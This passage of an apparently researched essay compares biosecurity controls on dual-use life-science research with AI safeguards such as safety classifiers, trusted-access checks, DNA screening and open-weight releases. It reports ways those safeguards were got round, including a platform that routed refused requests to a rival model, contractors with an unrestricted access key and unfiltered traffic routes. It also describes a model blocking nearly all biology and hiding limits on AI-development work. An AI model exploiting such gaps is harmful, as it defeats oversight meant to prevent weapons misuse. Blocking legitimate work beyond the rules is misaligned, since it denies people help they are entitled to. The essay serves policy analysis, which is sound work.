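| Funding pause, 2014 | Three kinds of virus and two expected outcomes | Stopped funding temporarily |
| Review framework, 2017 | Expected creation of a potential pandemic pathogen | Required review before funding |
| US policy, 2026 | Seven outcomes for any agent, if serious harm is possible | Stopped funding |

Asilomar is the main exception. Under the NIH guidelines that followed, work with recombinant or synthetic DNA could require a safety review because of the general method it used, so gene editing and DNA synthesis were never entirely free of rules. But the guidelines set conditions on how laboratories used a method, with light rules for harmless experiments, and did not try to keep the method from anyone.

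The bird flu case is a partial exception, because the NSABB tried for about three months to restrict methods, though only the details of two experiments. Overall, general methods remained available to nearly everyone, sometimes with safety conditions, while prohibitions applied to narrower targets.

A ban on DNA synthesis would have stopped a large part of modern medicine in order to prevent a small number of experiments. Removing a model's induction heads because someone might use them to read a virology protocol would similarly disable a general ability to prevent a few dangerous uses.

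### What the rules missed

Rules based on an experiment's expected results can miss dangerous results that nobody expected. The mousepox researchers weren't looking for a virus that could defeat a vaccine, so a form they filled in honestly beforehand would have raised no alarm. Even once the result was known, the 2012 policy wouldn't have covered their experiment, because mousepox wasn't on its list of agents. The 2026 policy has no such list and requires scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. That may prevent further experiments, but the researchers will already know the result.

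Lists of agents have a related weakness, since a new or modified organism may not match any entry. In 2007, Miller and Selgelid suggested defining agents by what they do instead. The 2026 policy moves toward this approach, and the complaints about it show that such definitions are harder to apply than a list. Reasonable experts can disagree about whether an experiment might cause "significant negative societal consequences", while anyone can check whether a virus is on a list. Developers who filter training data for AI models face the same choice between a blocklist, which is predictable, and a classifier, whose errors are harder to foresee.

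Advances in general methods also weakened the controls on biological agents. In 2005, US researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The advocacy group Third World Network describes this as the first deliberate creation of a pandemic strain. Once a laboratory can build a virus from its published genetic sequence, locking up samples offers less protection. Governments have responded by asking DNA suppliers to screen their orders, although the new US policy covers only federal grantees (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*).

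Most of the US rules also apply only to recipients of federal money. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report privately funded work of this kind, but it states that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

Finally, the ban exempts work done purely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution that the government considers a security concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. Nextgov reports in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that a government group will monitor AI in biology instead. The exemption makes sense if the main obstacle to creating a dangerous organism is making it in a laboratory rather than designing it.

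### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

Many biosecurity experts have believed that using a published method requires tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone can read that cells should look healthy before the next step and still not know what healthy cells look like. If these experts are right, publishing a method gives an outsider much less than the ability to use it, and leaving general methods unrestricted is less dangerous than it sounds.

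A language model might weaken this barrier because, unlike a paper, it can answer questions and look at photographs of a failed experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructor or protocols.

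Using a harmless stand-in, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but AI help did seem to get people further. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model fitted after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

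The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

It also gives mixed evidence on the importance of tacit knowledge. Despite eight weeks in a good laboratory, 144 of 153 people failed to complete the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory skills by watching. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials or DNA sequences. These are mistakes in written knowledge,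 which better models could correct without any progress on manual skill.

Other evidence also suggests that the barrier is mainly physical. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also cites critics who think the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated. They report that newer models can accurately guide a user through difficult virological work, but this doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

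The distinction matters for safety tests of new models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, an existing one, by asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model helped materially, but the trial had few participants and one significant outlier. It also involved no laboratory work, so it couldn't measure tacit skill or show whether the plans would work.

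Hong and colleagues' participants also had an easier job than an attacker in some respects, because they didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. But the models they used are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might get more out of AI than a beginner would. The result measures how much one generation of models helped beginners, and it isn't a lasting property of laboratory work.

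### Where the comparison with AI holds

In both the life sciences and AI, a general mechanism has many more good uses than bad ones, and the bad uses rely on the same steps as the good ones. The life sciences' preference for narrow restrictions therefore supports restricting a model's dangerous knowledge or particular uses before its ability to learn in context. Some developers of protein models leave viral sequences out of the training data, which is similar to regulating a list of dangerous agents.

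AI companies also have trouble judging intent. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, and the company said it was hard to determine what the users intended. A funding agency has the advantage of knowing who its applicants are and having months to read a proposal.

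Unexpected results are probably a bigger problem for AI than for biology. A biologist could reasonably fail to predict the result of one experiment, but a developer who trains a model on a vast range of text may discover only afterwards that it has learned to exploit software flaws. Anthropic had this experience when models it had not trained on cyber tasks became much better at them.

### Where it breaks down

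Making and storing a dangerous virus without being infected takes equipment and skilled staff that a government can inspect. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but anyone can rent it. Asilomar's compromise depended on containment, and nothing equivalent exists once a company has published a model's weights.

The need for tacit knowledge protects against only some of the harms that AI could cause. Making a biological weapon still requires a person to work in a laboratory. Breaking into a computer network doesn't, and the model can carry out many of the steps itself, so this barrier offers no reassurance about cybersecurity.

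Capable models may also undermine older biological safeguards. Withholding a paper's methods works only if few readers can reconstruct them, and a model with enough general knowledge could help more readers do so. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners in a laboratory little help of this kind, but the results don't show what a newer model could do for a virologist.

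AI developers are better off in one respect, because they can train the next model on filtered data, delete a module or change the weights, and then test what the model can still do. Nobody can make biologists forget a published method or remove every copy of it, and the mousepox paper is still available. A regulator also has no comparable way to test what readers could do with a paper before a journal publishes it. But developers keep this advantage only while they control the weights, and releasing an open-weight model is much more like publishing a method.

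## Can use be restricted while the mechanism is left intact?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict how people use it without changing the weights. It can inspect each request before the model answers, inspect the answer before the user sees it, and check who the user is. Shumailov and colleagues recommended filters of this kind because deleting knowledge from a model can't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. Anthropic now relies mainly on such controls to keep its strongest models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

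### How a classifier decides

A safety classifier is a second AI system that watches the traffic to and from the main model. Anthropic makes its classifiers from versions of Claude that it has instructed or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a collection of rules about which biology questions to allow and which to block, and ask experts inside and outside the company to comment.
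2. They produce training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them.
3. The classifier then looks for forbidden tasks in users' requests and for harmful content in the model's output.
4. If it finds any, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, takes over the request.

The last step makes a false alarm less annoying, since a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

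Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026, it introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results and give clinicians more support. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

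The 85% is the drop in fallbacks, not an error rate. If there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, about 150 would remain, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those come from legitimate users or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic expects more false alarms because it deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and a stricter setting could catch at most five more harmful ones.

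According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the classifiers on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use these models to review code for security, patch known flaws or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The classifiers may interrupt someone who analyses malware or tests whether an exploit works.

People get past classifiers. In 2025, Anthropic described a second layer of more powerful classifiers that search for such attempts offline. This layer can help the company find an account it should close, but by then the user may already have the answer.

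Users also can't work around a restriction they don't know about. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on helping people develop frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make these limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

### When the same request can serve either purpose

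The hardest requests to classify are those that both a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher would send. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Beneficial use | Harmful use | What the classifier did |
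|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations that make chikungunya virus more harmful | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Blocked the original requests |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | A virus that could cause a pandemic | Kept the work to weaker models |
| Poxvirus genes that disable immune defences | Weakening a virus | Preserving or strengthening a virus's ability to evade immunity, or transferring it to another virus | Allowed the work |
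| A collection of venom molecules and a tool to optimise them | Painkillers | Paralysing agents | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigned toxins | Medicines | Toxic agents | Allowed most of the work |

The first two projects belong to the gain-of-function research that biologists have argued about for more than a decade. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the application focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to strengthen it. The classifier was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and it worked as intended in the last two cases, where the researchers were experts working on new molecules.

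Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

A little probability theory shows why a better classifier won't solve this problem. After reading a request, the odds that its sender is malicious are

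odds after = odds before × P(text | malicious sender) / P(text | legitimate sender)

If an attacker writes exactly what a vaccine researcher would write, the text doesn't change the odds that the sender is malicious. If one in 10,000 people who send a certain request is malicious, the company can block them all or answer them all, but it can't identify the attacker by reading the requests more closely. Anthropic similarly concludes that a classifier can't both enable the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical dual-use areas, and that it needs information about the account and the institution behind it.

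The classifiers still had some effect. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. That estimate is hard to check because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques. Anthropic also describes only the cases it detected.

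In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder credits the company with blocking five concerning chats and points out that no law required it to. Crediting it with blocking all five is too generous, since the classifier let through much of the work in three of the cases.

### Checking the customer

Trusted-access programmes try to lower the share of malicious users by screening applicants before they can send requests. Suppose a check rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, about one approved user in 95,000 will be. The company can then relax its classifiers for approved users with less risk than if it relaxed them for everyone.

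In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals and divided it into three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, while Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth for Specialized Access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It considers whether it can verify the organisation, whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and who ultimately benefits from the work. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

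Approved users get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. By default, Anthropic retains their data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own code and systems, so a security firm needs separate approval before its staff use the model on a client's network.

Restricting use leaves approved users with nearly all of the model's ability, without retraining the model or removing anything from it. GRAM's switchable modules would also let a company serve different users from one model, but it would have to build the modules in from the start of training.

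Programmes for biologists have developed more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos class. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. OpenAI has a programme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. It reviews their biosafety and security controls and their planned work before allowing more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

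A customer check establishes who someone is and where they work more easily than what they will do with the results. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Scientists may not know the purpose of their research. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work and could honestly have said so if asked about their intentions.

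A company therefore has to judge institutions and countries as well as individuals, which excludes some honest scientists because of where they work. It also favours large organisations. An independent security researcher can't get access to the higher tiers of Anthropic's programme, however good their reasons.

One company's restriction is much less effective if another company offers a similar model without it, because some of the users it turns away will go elsewhere. The chikungunya researchers had access to Claude through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. The platform's developer added a mechanism that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

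### DNA synthesis screening

The closest counterpart in the life sciences is the screening of DNA orders. A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it from a specialised supplier. A supplier that screens uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Harmless sequences go through, and so can dangerous ones if the customer is, say, a recognised vaccine laboratory. DNA synthesis remains available for every other purpose.

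DNA screening checks both the content and the customer, as AI companies do, and it shares the weaknesses of their checks. The software has to recognise a dangerous sequence, and Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at several universities have warned that AI models can already create sequences that evade it. Screening also works only where suppliers do it, and Gounder counts it among the gaps that the Anthropic cases reveal.

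| Control | What it examines | Who decides | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The request and the answer | An AI system, under the company's rules | Harmful work that looks like ordinary research |
| Trusted access | The customer, their institution and their security | The company, sometimes with the government | An approved user with a hidden or unknown purpose |
| DNA screening | The ordered sequence and the customer | The supplier's software and staff | Sequences the software doesn't recognise, and orders from suppliers that don't screen |

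DNA screening has an advantage over a classifier because it comes later. Someone who has designed a virus with the help of a model, even an unrestricted one, still has to obtain the DNA, so a supplier has a chance to stop them. This protection weakens if laboratories make the DNA themselves. Benchtop machines can make short pieces, which are not screened unless the manufacturer has built screening into the machine.

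### 133 million exchanges without a filter

A classifier can also fail because it isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biology classifiers had been off for all traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers were off from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

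The cause was a flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached the people and systems that might have noticed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards, leaving only 62 unexplained. However, the search relied on the model's judgement of which messages were harmful, and it could only find misuse after it had happened.

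The models and classifiers hadn't malfunctioned. Anthropic had failed to connect them, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped. Suppose 2% of harmful requests arrive by a route without a classifier, and the classifier misses 1% of the others. The share that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98%

Making the classifier ten times as accurate would lower this only to about 2.1%, whereas closing the unprotected route would lower it to 1%.

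Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of similar gaps. He thinks someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than fooled them. He also describes another incident from the same risk report, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

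The best argument for changing the model as well as filtering its use is that a company has to attach a classifier to every route by which people reach the model, including those that only its staff and contractors use. If the company had left virology papers out of the training data, the model would have lacked that knowledge on every route. The contractors could still have put a paper in the prompt, but they would have had to find it first.

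### What survives the release of the weights

All of Anthropic's controls depend on users having to send their requests to servers that enforce those controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented hardware, without an account or a classifier. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters to its own service, but users who dislike the filters can run the same weights elsewhere.

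| Restriction | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Work on every route where the company has attached them | Users can leave them out |
| Customer checks, monitoring and bans | Work as long as users can't disguise who they are | Stop working, since users need no account |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Users can attack them only through prompts, unless the company offers fine-tuning | A little fine-tuning often undoes them |
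| Removable modules | The company can switch them on for approved users | Only deleted modules stay off |
| Filtered training data | Leaves the model without the knowledge unless a prompt supplies it | Does the same, until someone fine-tunes the model on suitable data |

The restrictions that preserve the most ability for approved users are the first to disappear when a developer releases the weights. Releasing the weights does not by itself undo data filtering or module deletion, but these methods also take the ability away from approved users, who would have to restore it or use another model.

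A hosted model is also easier to correct than an open-weight one. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block by retraining a small classifier, and could tighten the block the same way if it discovered a new danger. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

Keeping the weights private doesn't keep every ability private, because another model can be trained on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic's classifiers don't carry over to the copies. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help the copy achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those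 subjects, because the copy acquires general reasoning ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, but the finding is plausible, because a lab's model may already have the biological knowledge from pretraining and lack only the ability to reason well with it.

Some users already combine hosted models with their own. In one weapons case in the September report, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but the researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could not switch that model off.
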